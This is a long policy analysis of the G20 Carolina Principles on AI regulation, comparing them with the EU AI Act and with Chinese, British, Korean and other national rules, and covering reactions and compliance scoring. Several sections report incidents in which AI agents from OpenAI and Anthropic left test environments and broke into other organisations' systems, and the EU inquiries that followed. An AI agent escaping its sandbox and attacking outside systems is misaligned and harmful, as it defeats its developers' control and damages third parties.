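The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models fit the Principles best, because no sector regulator is responsible for such models. One duty requires developers to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do, whereas the FDA's proposed master file would be voluntary.

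Incident reporting for the most capable models also fills a gap, since a hospital regulator would not normally hear about an accident at an AI laboratory. The duty to have a copyright policy adds less, because its main purpose is to make developers respect the opt-outs that EU law already gave copyright owners.

For high-risk AI in products, the Act generally leaves supervision to the authority already responsible for the product, as III.1 recommends. For cars and aircraft, it goes further and leaves nearly all the requirements to those sectors' own laws. But a company that makes software for reading X-rays has to manage risks under both medical device law and the AI Act. It may combine the paperwork, which removes only some of the duplication.

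The rules on hiring conflict most with the ministers' preference. EU law already prohibits employers from discriminating by sex, race, age and several other characteristics, and data protection law limits decisions that software makes alone. An employment regulator could have applied those laws to recruitment software and asked for new powers if the laws proved too weak.

The EU's best reply is that a rejected applicant rarely knows how the software ranked the candidates, and so may never discover grounds for a case. The records the Act requires would help a regulator or court find out. This is a real gap, though a narrower law could also have filled it. Credit scoring fits III.1 better than hiring does, because financial supervisors will normally enforce the Act's high-risk rules against banks.

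For high-risk systems, the Act requires results, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and leaves the technical detail to standards bodies, which is close to what the ministers wanted in III.4. The delay fits less well with III.3, which calls for a "stable" and "predictable" path, because the EU agreed on it less than three months before the original deadline, when careful companies had already paid to prepare. The EU also could not cite "operational evidence" under III.5 that the high-risk rules were badly calibrated, because nobody had yet had to follow them.

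### Musk's attack

Elon Musk criticised the EU on the first day of the meeting, with Henna Virkkunen in the audience. When Kratsios asked him what foreign governments should and should not do, Musk replied that in the EU "the regulation level is extraordinarily high, and things are generally default illegal", and that this slows new technologies down, according to Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026).

This is a poor description of the AI Act. A developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a general-purpose model, and a company can sell most AI software without any check by an authority. But Musk was talking about technology in general, and cars support his point better. European authorities must approve a new type of car before it goes on sale, while American manufacturers certify their own.

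He also had a point about the burden on AI companies, which often have to change their products to operate in the EU, as Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026) noted in April. In the same article, Magnus Brunner, the European commissioner for internal affairs, conceded that Europe can be slow and inflexible, but argued that it offers certainty because "we have one AI Act for 450 million people", whereas American states each write their own rules. The EU weakened that argument a month later by changing the AI Act's dates.

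### Virkkunen's reply

Virkkunen, who is responsible for technology policy at the Commission, defended the Act without attacking the American approach. She told Axios that she did not see the difference as "so like black and white". Europe has "regulation in advance", she said, while in the United States similar protections often come through court cases. According to The Next Web, she also said there were hundreds of state-level rules. Digital Journal's *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules, says EU tech chief* (2026), a report by the French agency AFP, described her as playing down the difference between the two approaches.

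The Next Web tested her claim against a settlement that Meta reached with 51 attorneys general in August. Meta agreed to limit teenagers' use of Instagram and Facebook, at a cost of $12.19 billion over ten years. The settlement shows that American courts can produce strict rules, but it concerns social media and has little bearing on AI models.

Washington's treatment of frontier models is better evidence for her view. Altman told Axios that the administration had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model before release. He said the process was voluntary, but "we of course did it." Virkkunen said the EU was still working on a "blueprint" for testing before deployment and for early access by trusted partners, and was discussing it with the G7. The United States had warned the G20 against heavy regulation, yet it had a working programme for pre-release government access to models before the EU did.

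She was equally conciliatory about innovation, and wanted to simplify the EU's rules and make business there "easier, simpler, faster". In an interview at the New Delhi summit in February, she presented regulation and innovation as compatible, according to Telecom Live's *Rules are necessary for AI, but they must support innovation*. She usually argues that people adopt technology they trust. Asked in June what success would look like in five years, she said the EU wanted to make sure that "people can trust our technologies" (Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026)).

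Virkkunen was more worried about rogue models. After the meeting she told Bloomberg that governments should prepare together for such risks, but added, "It's not easy to agree among so many different countries", The Star reported. Her remark suggests that she accepted the Principles as what countries could agree on, even though they do not cover rogue models, and expected to pursue the subject elsewhere.

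### Tariffs and dependence on American technology

The US and the EU disagreed over digital rules before the Principles were proposed. The Trump administration has used tariffs and other measures to press the EU to ease rules that large American technology companies oppose, according to The Star. In November 2025, Lutnick told EU trade officials that further tariff relief would depend on how the EU applied its digital rules. He asked for a "more balanced" approach to American companies, not for the rules to be repealed. A European official replied that steel and aluminium were a separate matter from digital rules, according to a Euronews report carried by Youboox.

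The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus the week before. European companies had also asked for a delay to the AI Act, and the missing standards were a practical reason to grant one. US pressure may have contributed to the delay without being decisive.

The Commission continued to apply its rules to American companies even as the EU endorsed the principles. On 31 August, the day before the ministers met, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. OpenAI has four months to comply with the extra duties this brings.

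The EU also needs American models. In late May, Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco to learn about Mythos and ask for access to it, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). About two weeks later, the US export controls cut off foreign users, including Europeans, from Anthropic's newest models.

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had already told the G20's Johannesburg summit that Europe would invest in "large sovereign AI compute infrastructures" for researchers, start-ups and hospitals (*Statement by President von der Leyen at the G20 Summit, Session III*). Dunne thought the EU's plans for technological sovereignty were meant to gain time rather than shut others out, and noted that they leave room for American partners.

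### The Commission's inquiries

On 1 September, while Kratsios was presenting the Principles in Chapel Hill, the Commission confirmed its first requests for information under the AI Act. It had written to more than 30 AI providers, mostly about safety and copyright, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said, according to The Next Web. The Commission's enforcement powers were only a month old, so the timing was not necessarily a message to Washington. A request for information is also not an accusation, and with so many recipients, this round looks more like a survey of the industry than a search for one offender.

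In October the Commission followed with narrower requests, asking OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents over the summer in which their AI agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations. The Commission wanted more detail and asked whether any of the victims were in the EU.

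On 9 October, Virkkunen said that the AI Act was adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Some lawyers doubted this the same month, because the incidents happened during tests and the Act exempts research. The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which may not describe the escaped agents, since their developers had not meant them to reach the real world.

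On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, and Reuters relayed the story the same day (Cyprus News Agency, *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI*, 2026). Bloomberg's unnamed sources said proceedings could open in December or slip to January. They thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would be one way around the exemption. But a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

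Opening proceedings would be consistent with the Principles, since the Commission would be applying an existing law. If the companies won on the research exemption, the EU could fine a developer for mishandling the risks of a model on sale but not for losing control of one in testing. Point III.2 would then support an amendment to close that gap by making the AI Act stricter.

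## China, Canada, Britain and other members

China, like the EU, already had AI-specific rules in force when it endorsed the Principles. One requires companies to go through a government check before offering a chatbot to the public, which is closer to David Sacks's "FDA for AI" than anything in American or European law.

### China's rules for chatbots and generated content

China regulates AI one kind of service at a time rather than through a single law. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also censors the internet. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must assess its security and file details of its algorithm with the CAC. In practice, officials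 also test the model, and the company waits for the result before launching the service publicly.

Under a 2024 Chinese technical standard, TC260-003, companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it is not supposed to answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it is supposed to answer. Unacceptable content includes discrimination and anything that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state.

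The check therefore mostly covers a chatbot's answers, not whether the model can break into a hospital's network. The Measures also exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public, so they would not cover an agent that escaped during a laboratory test, as OpenAI's did.

A second set of rules, on labelling, took effect on 1 September 2025, a year before the Chapel Hill meeting opened. Providers must put a visible or audible label on generated content that could mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must look for the hidden label and warn users when they find it. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months.

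The labelling rules would pass the test in III.2 fairly easily, because laws against fraud and defamation do not help a viewer tell which videos are fake. The filing system is a worse fit. The CAC is an existing regulator, as III.1 prefers, but its chatbot rules cover every subject a user might ask about, so they are not really "sector-specific". A company that waits months for clearance could also complain about the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption" in III.6. But the filing system, like the EU AI Act, was already law when the ministers met, and they did not ask anyone to repeal existing laws.

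### What Chinese officials said about the meeting

Two Chinese ministries published accounts of the Chapel Hill meeting, and neither gave a reason for endorsing the Principles. Yin Hejun, the science minister, told the meeting that AI brings both opportunities and challenges and that countries need to respond together, according to 东方财富网's *科技部部长阴和俊率团赴美国出席2026年二十国集团创新部长级会议* (2026). He described China's approach as people-centred and offered Chinese help in closing the gap between countries with AI and those without it. The report says the ministers reached consensus on policy principles for AI and emerging technologies, but it does not use the name "Carolina Principles" or mention the preference for existing regulators.

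Jiang Chenghua, China's vice-minister of commerce, was further from the American position. He quoted President Xi Jinping's call for a global governance framework with broad support, Yicai reported, and said the United Nations should be the main channel for setting AI standards. In New Delhi seven months earlier, Michael Kratsios had "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The two governments could still endorse the same sentence on sovereignty and "international discussions", because it neither promotes a global framework nor excludes one.

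Jiang also called openness part of AI's nature and defended open-source development. This put him closer to Mark Zuckerberg, who had argued at the same meeting against restricting open-weight models, than to the American companies that keep their best models closed. The ministers took no position on open models.

Yin was already in Mexico on 2 September, the day Howard Lutnick announced the agreement on the Principles. TMTPost (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, reports that his visit ran from 2 to 4 September and ended with an agreement on scientific cooperation between the two countries' ministries. Yin would have had to settle China's position before he left, which may explain why Kratsios told reporters on 1 September that China had signed. The Mexican agreement also shows that the Principles do little to tie a member to American technology.

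### Reasons and guesses

The nearest thing to an official explanation was a comment about the G20 as a whole, not the Principles. On 2 September a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the finance ministers' failure to agree a full statement that week. Guo Jiakun, the ministry's spokesman, replied that China had taken an active and constructive part in every track of the US presidency, according to Securities Times (2026). China had just held out against language on trade imbalances at the finance meeting, which gave it some reason to be agreeable at the meeting on the Principles.

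China's published positions show that it could easily accept the text, but not why it did. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 already called for respect for national sovereignty. Point III.9 of the Principles supports "domestic technological capabilities", a goal Chinese industrial policy has pursued for years.

*美國白宮科技政策辦公室（OSTP）與商務部主導提出的《新興技術卡羅萊納原則》* (陳, 2026), a Taiwanese commentary, suggests two reasons for China's endorsement. One is that Beijing liked the clause against new AI regulators because it already governs AI through the Cyberspace Administration of China, but the published text has no such clause. The other is that signing spared China diplomatic isolation and made the EU look more isolated instead. This is possible, but 陳 cites no official for it, and the EU also endorsed the text.

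The Global Times (2026), a state-run Chinese newspaper, said in a headline on 11 September that the Principles hide America's selfish calculations. In the accompanying commentary, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai argued that Washington wants light rules abroad so that its companies can sell chips, cloud services and models as one package, while it denies advanced chips to China. In the scholar's view, poorer countries would find AI easier to adopt at first but would then depend on foreign suppliers, because being able to use AI does not mean being able to build it.

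The point about dependence is good, and the shutdown of Anthropic's models in June supports it. The argument about rules is weaker, because the ministers' text does not favor American products and a Chinese company could benefit just as much from light regulation in Brazil or Indonesia. The commentary does not mention that China had endorsed the Principles nine days earlier. The piece is one academic's opinion, not government policy, but its publication in a state newspaper suggests that Beijing felt no need to defend the text at home.

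### China's own organisation for AI

Six weeks before Chapel Hill, China started its own international AI body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Representatives of China and 28 other countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). The body is to be an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing.

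The new organisation differs from the Carolina Principles in both membership and wording. Its founders mention safety and global governance, which the ministers at Chapel Hill left out. The Chinese foreign ministry presents it as a response to the wishes of the Global South, the poorer countries that fear being left behind. But the agreement only sets out purposes, and China's record at home gives some reason to ask whether "safe" would describe a model that causes no accidents or one that avoids forbidden subjects.

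China could accept the US text in September and still recruit members for its own organisation in October, because the Principles leave members free to cooperate voluntarily with whomever they like.

### The attack on American companies

Members reached consensus at Chapel Hill despite tensions between the United States and China over AI. Earlier that week, The Star reported, a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV had called leading American models "distorted". The account accused the United States of using safety limits to control the technology, and criticised Anthropic for withholding its most powerful models from China. Apart from the brief controls in June, no US rule barred Anthropic from selling to Chinese customers, so the criticism of Anthropic was largely about the company's own choice.

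American officials were friendlier in public. Kratsios told reporters that his meeting with Yin had been "great", according to Rozen and Whittington. Lutnick told Bloomberg Television that he and his Chinese counterparts had "really talked about how we could work together", but also said he saw no reason to relax the controls that keep the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China.

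Neither China nor the United States gave up an argument by signing the Ministerial Statement. In its sixth pillar, the ministers seek to address "technology transfer requirements not on a voluntary basis", a long-standing American complaint about China. The same sentence covers "policies and practices that may affect fair market competition", which Chinese diplomats could quote against the US chip controls.

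### Training on another model's answers

Lutnick told Axios on 1 September that China would stay behind the United States because Chinese open-weight models learn from American ones. "It's teacher-student," he said, arguing that a student who is still learning from the teacher cannot be in the lead.

He was describing distillation. A developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This is much cheaper than paying experts to write them, and it can pass on skills that the stronger model's developer spent heavily to create. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

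Soon after the meeting, the US government accused Chinese companies of distillation, which here means training their models on the outputs of American ones. Distillation is not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use by competitors in their terms of service.

Outsiders cannot easily check the accusation, because a finished model contains no reliable record of where its training data came from. Lutnick's comparison to a student and teacher is also less reassuring than he made it sound, because a developer a few months behind a rival can still take its customers by charging less. Rozen and Whittington noted that Chinese open-weight models were becoming more popular with companies in the United States.

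The accusation is also hard to reconcile with the Justice Department's argument, in its brief supporting OpenAI, that a model may learn statistical patterns from newspaper articles without permission. Chinese developers could say that they too only learned patterns. American companies could reply that a distilled chatbot competes directly with the one it learned from, and that Ross Intelligence lost its case over that kind of use. But US copyright law generally does not protect text without a human author, so the American companies would have to rely mainly on their contracts with customers, which are hard to enforce against a company in Hangzhou or Beijing.

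The Ministerial Statement is of little help to them. The ministers, including China's, recognised the importance of trade secrets and of "remedies against misappropriation". But an answer that a company sells to any paying customer is hardly secret, and the ministers left remedies to the "applicable legal frameworks", so remedies in China depend on Chinese law.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The Chapel Hill meeting fell between two presidential visits. Trump had gone to Beijing in May, where he and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Xi was due in Washington on 24 September, three weeks after the meeting. Neither government had much to gain from a quarrel over a non-binding text so soon before his visit, which may best explain China's cooperation, though no official has given this reason.

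China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade talks shortly before the visit. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing its lead (Asia Times, 2026). Americans could as easily claim that Beijing took part because it wanted chips, but neither claim is evidence of what the negotiators thought.

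The two presidents then set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted side by side in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), gave the dialogue different names. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese State Council called it an "AI Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed on the new term.

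The channel is more specific than anything in the Carolina Principles. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Washington could use the channel to explain that the intrusion was an accident, not an attack. This would be useful even between governments that agree about nothing else. The channel would not prevent the accident, and it depends on a company promptly telling its own government what happened.

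CBS News reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. Two days after the summit ended, China called its dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. On 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would discuss "super intelligence" with China during the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. He hoped the two countries would build a channel for reporting risks and compare their methods of testing large models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). His wording suggests that the channel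 announced in September was not yet working.

### Canada and Britain

At the start of the meeting, a Canadian government spokesperson said the country's delegation would urge countries to balance innovation with "public trust and safety", Geo News reported. The Principles contain only the first half of that phrase. The text was already finished, so the delegation could make its case only at the meeting itself. Canada was also in a trade war with the United States, which made a dispute over wording less attractive.

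Canada has little AI-specific law to defend. The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have put duties on the makers of "high-impact" systems and created a commissioner to help enforce those duties. It lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session. The federal government does have binding rules for its own use of automated decisions. Departments must score a system's likely impact before using it and take more precautions as the score rises.

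British minister Chris McDonald favoured a middle course, which Britain's existing policy already resembles. In a 2023 white paper, the British government decided against a general AI law and asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. This policy combines the sector approach of III.1 with most of the G20's 2019 principles, and shows that a government can prefer existing regulators and still name safety as a principle.

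Britain also has a specialist body, the AI Security Institute, to test frontier models, which fall outside the remit of its sector regulators. The institute makes no rules, so it is compatible with the Principles. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It could defend such a law under III.2, since no existing British regulator supervises those companies.

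### Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil

Japan's AI promotion act, which parliament passed in May 2025, is the closest in spirit to the Principles. It sets up a headquarters under the prime minister to plan research and wider use of AI. The government can investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and can advise the companies responsible, but the act contains no fines. Ryosei Akazawa, the industry minister, told reporters after the Chapel Hill meeting that Japan would work towards "social implementation to realize growth and prosperity using AI", according to Jiji Press. "Social implementation" is a common Japanese policy phrase for moving a technology from the laboratory into daily use.

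South Korea, by contrast, has a law that applies across sectors, as the EU's does. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. Companies that supply "high-impact" AI, for uses such as medical care, hiring and loan decisions, must manage its risks and provide for human oversight. The act also sets safety duties for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The penalties are weak, however. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which a large developer could easily absorb, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

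India has no general AI law. Government guidelines from November 2025 concluded that existing laws could deal with most of the risks and that lawmakers should fill gaps as they appear, which is nearly the test the ministers adopted in III.2 ten months later. India has already filled one gap by requiring online platforms, since February 2026, to label realistic AI-generated content and remove unlawful material within three hours of an official order. Australia reached a similar position in December 2025, when its National AI Plan relied on existing law instead of the mandatory safeguards the government had proposed earlier.

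Besides covering copyright, Brazil's bill would ban some uses of AI and regulate others according to risk, with extra duties for uses such as hiring, education and health. People affected by a high-risk system could ask for an explanation, contest the result and have a person review it. The data protection authority would coordinate regulation, but sector regulators would keep their powers.

### What endorsement asked members to change

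Endorsing the Principles did not oblige any member to change its law. They can still affect what a government does next, in ways that depend on the rules it already has. The table sorts ten of the 20 members that endorsed them.

| Members | AI rules when the ministers met | What the Principles ask |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, Canada, India, Australia | Mainly existing law, with some specific rules | Continue, and look for a gap before adding a law |
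| Japan | A general law without fines | Almost nothing |
| China | Binding rules for particular services | Keep existing rules under review, and aim new ones at gaps |
| EU, South Korea | Binding laws across sectors | The same, though the text prefers sector rules |
| Brazil | A bill covering all sectors | Check the bill for duplication before enacting it |

The United States belongs in the first row because of its federal law, though California and other states have their own AI rules. For the EU and South Korea, the pressure applies mostly to amendments. A Korean minister who wanted to raise the fines could argue that the existing law was too weak to work, and III.5 would support a review.

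Brazil has the most to consider, because the phrase "any new regulation" in III.2 fits its bill better than a law already in force. Opponents could argue that the country's consumer and data protection laws already do much of what the bill would do. Brazilian data protection law, for instance, lets people request a review of decisions that software makes alone. The bill's supporters could answer that this right does not guarantee review by a person, and that the bill leaves hospitals to the health regulator and banks to the central bank.

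## Reactions to the endorsement and its effect so far

American business and the Trump administration quickly welcomed the endorsement. On 2 September Neil Bradley, chief policy officer of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, praised Howard Lutnick and Michael Kratsios for building consensus among the ministers. In the Chamber's *U.S. Chamber Welcomes G20 Ministerial Focus on Innovation and Prosperity* (2026), he called the private sector "the engine to unlock prosperity" and said it had to work with governments to get "sensible regulatory frameworks". He did not name the Carolina Principles or any law he wanted a government to drop.

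Companies that sell in many countries have reason to like the agreement, because they already know how to comply with banking or medical rules, and a separate AI law in each market would cost them more. TechRepublic thought the agreement could reduce the pressure for new AI regulators, but expected companies to keep facing very different national rules on privacy, cybersecurity and intellectual property.

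On 4 September President Trump wrote on Truth Social that everyone had agreed on "SMART Rules and Standards, NOT more Regulation". WCBM's *President Trump Just Scored a Major AI Win at the G20* (2026), a column that the radio station republished from the conservative site Townhall, quoted his post and called the agreement a "policy of non-regulation". Both descriptions leave out III.2, in which the ministers allow new regulation where existing law has a gap. The columnist also argued that private enterprise, not government, drives progress. That argument fits poorly with the agreement, whose first part is largely about spending public money on research.

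### The protests in Chapel Hill

On the second day of the meeting, protesters gathered outside the Carolina Inn, the university hotel where the ministers met. *Protesters gather outside Carolina Inn during G20 forum* (ABC11, 2026) reported about 150 protesters, while *UNC Students and Activists Protest AI-Focused G20 Event at the Carolina Inn* (Taylor, 2026) and *Tech CEOs want the world to embrace AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported "hundreds". The reporters may have counted at different times.

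The protesters blocked the street and made as much noise as they could to imitate a large data centre. Isabelle Lynn, who spoke for the student group Sunrise UNC, said they wanted to show the university's chancellor, Lee Roberts, and "the tech billionaires that we're paying attention".

Their complaints were mostly about data centres and money. A student who gave his name only as Rob said that data centres were polluting water and air. Melisande Timblin, a graduate of the university, accused developers of promising hundreds of jobs that would last only during construction. Kathleen Dalton, a retired faculty member, feared that the AI boom would collapse and people would lose their pensions. But Lochlan McQueen, a student at the scene who hopes to work in AI, told ABC11 that he was proud of the university for hosting the meeting.

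The crowd was small, but its main complaint, about data centres, is common. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Reuters count of 142 demonstrations against data centres across 42 states in July, and a poll in which two-thirds of Americans opposed one being built in their area. Dozens of local governments in North Carolina have paused data centre projects or tightened their zoning rules.

Company heads at the meeting answered some of these concerns. ABC11's *Policymakers, tech leaders discuss AI growth, workforce needs at G20 event* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang compared AI infrastructure to roads and water pipes and said that AI investment was creating "hundreds of thousands" of jobs. Tom Brown of Anthropic said that the major laboratories had signed a pledge to supply their own power and could return some to the grid. Another answer is that Loudoun County in Virginia, which has more data centres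 than anywhere else, has cut its residential property tax rate every year for a decade.

These replies are uneven. Brown's reply addresses electricity bills, but a developer that runs its own gas turbines may worsen local air pollution. Huang did not address Timblin's point about how long the jobs last. A county with the world's highest concentration of data centres is a poor guide to what a town with only one will earn.

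The protesters could not have studied the Principles, which the ministers published that day, but the text bears on their complaint. In III.7, the Principles support the "widespread deployment" of infrastructure for new technologies but do not mention its use of water or electricity. The Ministerial Statement lists "overly burdensome permitting processes" among the trade barriers the ministers want to address. That passage is about supply chains, though a developer might quote it against a local moratorium.

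### Unions, advocacy groups and think tanks

Organised critics were quieter than the students. By early December, no large union or national advocacy group appeared to have responded to the Principles. Such groups may have thought a non-binding text less urgent than the bills before Congress.

They also had less access than in earlier years. Devex's *What does the United States G20 presidency mean for the world* reports that the G20 had 13 engagement groups under South Africa's presidency. These are the official channels through which businesses, unions, women's organisations and others advise the governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised "a concentrated group" instead. Business kept its channel, the B20. The Chamber hosts it this year and expected more than 2,000 people at its summit in Washington in November.

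Two years earlier, four of these groups, representing civil society organisations, unions, think tanks and women's groups, had written to the G20 together about AI. Their *São Luís Declaration* (C20, L20, T20 and W20, 2024) said that AI could be pivotal for development if people shaped it to be "safe, secure, and trustworthy", but the ministers at Chapel Hill left out "safe".

German think tanks have been critical of the G20 more broadly. *Globale Ordnungspolitik in der Krise*, from KAS, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, describes a forum with an overloaded agenda and little effect. SWP, an institute that advises the German government and parliament, published the study *Finale in Miami* (Brozus, 2026) on 4 December. Its full title calls the US presidency "disruptive". Both papers are about the G20 or the presidency as a whole, so neither is a verdict on the Principles.

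### Whether the text shows agreement

TechRepublic called the accord an "illusion" and a fragile détente between governments that do not share a philosophy. On this view, the text is so vague that endorsing it proves nothing. Lutnick replied that consensus in the G20 is "no small feat" and that innovation had produced "a historic moment of unity".

Some evidence supports his view. Governments do object to non-binding wording they dislike, as China did that same week with the finance ministers' statement. The fact that no member blocked the Principles therefore shows that all 20 were willing to accept them.

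China's own AI organisation and the Paris Call suggest that G20 members want different things even though they endorsed the same principles, so "unity" is too strong a word. TechRepublic also overstates its case when it says that Washington and Beijing both gain from keeping guardrails low, because China checks chatbots before release and the text it endorsed lets it continue to do so.

### The companies' part in the meeting

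John Montavon, a former teacher who joined the protest, said he was not against technology but doubted that the people inside should decide how it develops. The scholar who criticised the Principles in the Global Times took the speeches as a sign that the administration and the technology companies now want the same policy, because Lutnick wanted AI companies to be free to train on copyrighted work and Huang warned against early rules.

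The wording of the Carolina Principles gives this complaint some support. The Principles mention the "private sector" seven times, as an investor, a source of advice on research priorities and a partner in training. They never mention unions, consumers or civil society, which are covered only by the phrase "other relevant stakeholders" in III.8.

Officials had finished the text before any of the company heads spoke, so the speeches could not have changed it. CNA's *Tech bosses press G20 to build data centers, but split on risk* (2026) reports that the speakers also disagreed with one another. The ministers adopted neither David Sacks's opposition to pre-approval nor Huang's rule about actual harm.

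The first reply covers only the two days in Chapel Hill. Companies could have lobbied the working group during the months of drafting, and outsiders cannot tell whether they did because the G20 has not published the drafts. Consulting the companies is sensible, since they know the most about their models. The better objection is that independent safety researchers, who also have useful knowledge, had no comparable place in the programme the press described.

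### The incidents with AI agents

The third criticism is that the ministers ignored the Hugging Face hack and did not mention AI agents in either main document. TechRepublic accused them of sidestepping "systemic automated threats".

The hosts could answer that a recent accident in one field did not belong in the Principles, which cover every new technology and took several months to prepare. A government that wants rules on agents can also justify them under III.2, or under III.5 when a technology's abilities change.

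This explanation fits the Principles better than the Ministerial Statement, where the ministers discuss AI by name and at length. They could have added a sentence there on sharing information about incidents without committing anyone to a new law. The subject was not too sensitive for the two most powerful members either, since Trump and Xi agreed three weeks later to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. These points make this criticism the hardest of the three to answer.

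### How the G20 Research Group scores compliance

The Principles will matter only if governments act on them. After each leaders' summit, the G20 Research Group in Toronto lists every commitment in the leaders' declaration and picks a few to track. *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) counted 174 commitments from Rio and assessed compliance with 13 of them. The group chooses commitments that reflect the breadth of the agenda and the host's priorities, and prefers those that members can measurably act on within a year.

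Each member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or doing the opposite. The group averages these scores and converts the average S into a percentage P:

P = 50 × (S + 1)

One of the Rio commitments was to work with digital platforms on transparency and responsibility. Thirteen members complied fully, seven partly, and Mexico not at all. With full compliance scored as 1, partial as 0 and none as −1, the average across the 21 members was 0.57, equivalent to 79% on a scale from 0 to 100%.

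If every member had complied only partly, the score would have been 50%, so 70% does not mean that members kept 70% of their promises.

Kirton (2026), in *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance*, gives averages for all the summits from 2008 to 2024.

| Commitments | Average compliance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| International talks on AI governance, New Delhi 2023 | 100% | G20 Research Group |
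| Transparency of digital platforms, Rio 2024 | 79% | Wu and Kaur |
| All 13 scored commitments, Rio 2024 | 70% | Wu and Kaur |
| Digital subjects, 2008 to 2024 (19 assessments) | 75% | Kirton |
| All subjects, 2008 to 2024 (447 assessments) | 71% | Kirton |

Digital promises thus score slightly above average, well below those on macroeconomic policy (81%) and well above those on crime and corruption (60%).

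### What the scores cannot show

The scores measure what governments did after a summit, but not whether they did it because of the summit. Argentina, for example, received full marks on the 2023 AI commitment for steps it might have taken even if the G20 had never mentioned AI. The G20 Research Group credited it with a seminar on web accessibility and AI, a regional conference, and a UN resolution that the General Assembly adopted by consensus. The group also counted Argentina's part in adopting the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, a more serious step, but negotiations on that treaty had begun the year before the New Delhi summit.

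The scores also don't account for how hard a promise is to keep. A member could comply with the 2023 promise by talking, and the group's guidelines accept verbal affirmation as a form of action. A promise to change a law would matter more, but it would be harder to keep and would probably score lower.

The United States scored 27% on the Rio commitments, the lowest of any member, and failed eight of the thirteen. President Biden had agreed to them in November 2024, two months before Trump took office. A later American president could abandon the Carolina Principles just as easily.

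The group has not scored the Principles so far because it takes commitments from leaders' declarations, and the Principles come from ministers. Their weak wording would not rule them out, since one of the thirteen Rio commitments, on fertiliser shortages, began "We also aim to", much like the phrase that opens each part of the Principles. Members scored 55% on that commitment.

### When non-binding texts change policy

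The G20 had achieved little on AI before the endorsement. Stal's *AI and the G20* finds that the summits in Riyadh, Rome and Bali mostly repeated existing commitments. In 2020 the G20 collected examples of national policies that advanced its 2019 principles, but governments could submit policies they had planned anyway.

Non-binding texts can end up in law. In 2023 the OECD revised the definition of an AI system in the recommendation behind the G20's 2019 principles. The EU then used almost the same words in the AI Act, where they help decide which companies the Act covers. A larger example is the 15% minimum tax on large multinational companies, which G20 leaders endorsed in 2021 and the EU, Britain, Japan and others later legislated for.

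In both cases lawmakers could copy something precise, a definition in one and a rate with detailed model rules in the other. The Carolina Principles give them much less to copy. They do not define "emerging technologies" and contain no number or model law. The test in III.2 is the part governments are most likely to copy. An official could paste it into the checklist that a ministry completes before proposing a new rule.

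### Uses of the Principles since September

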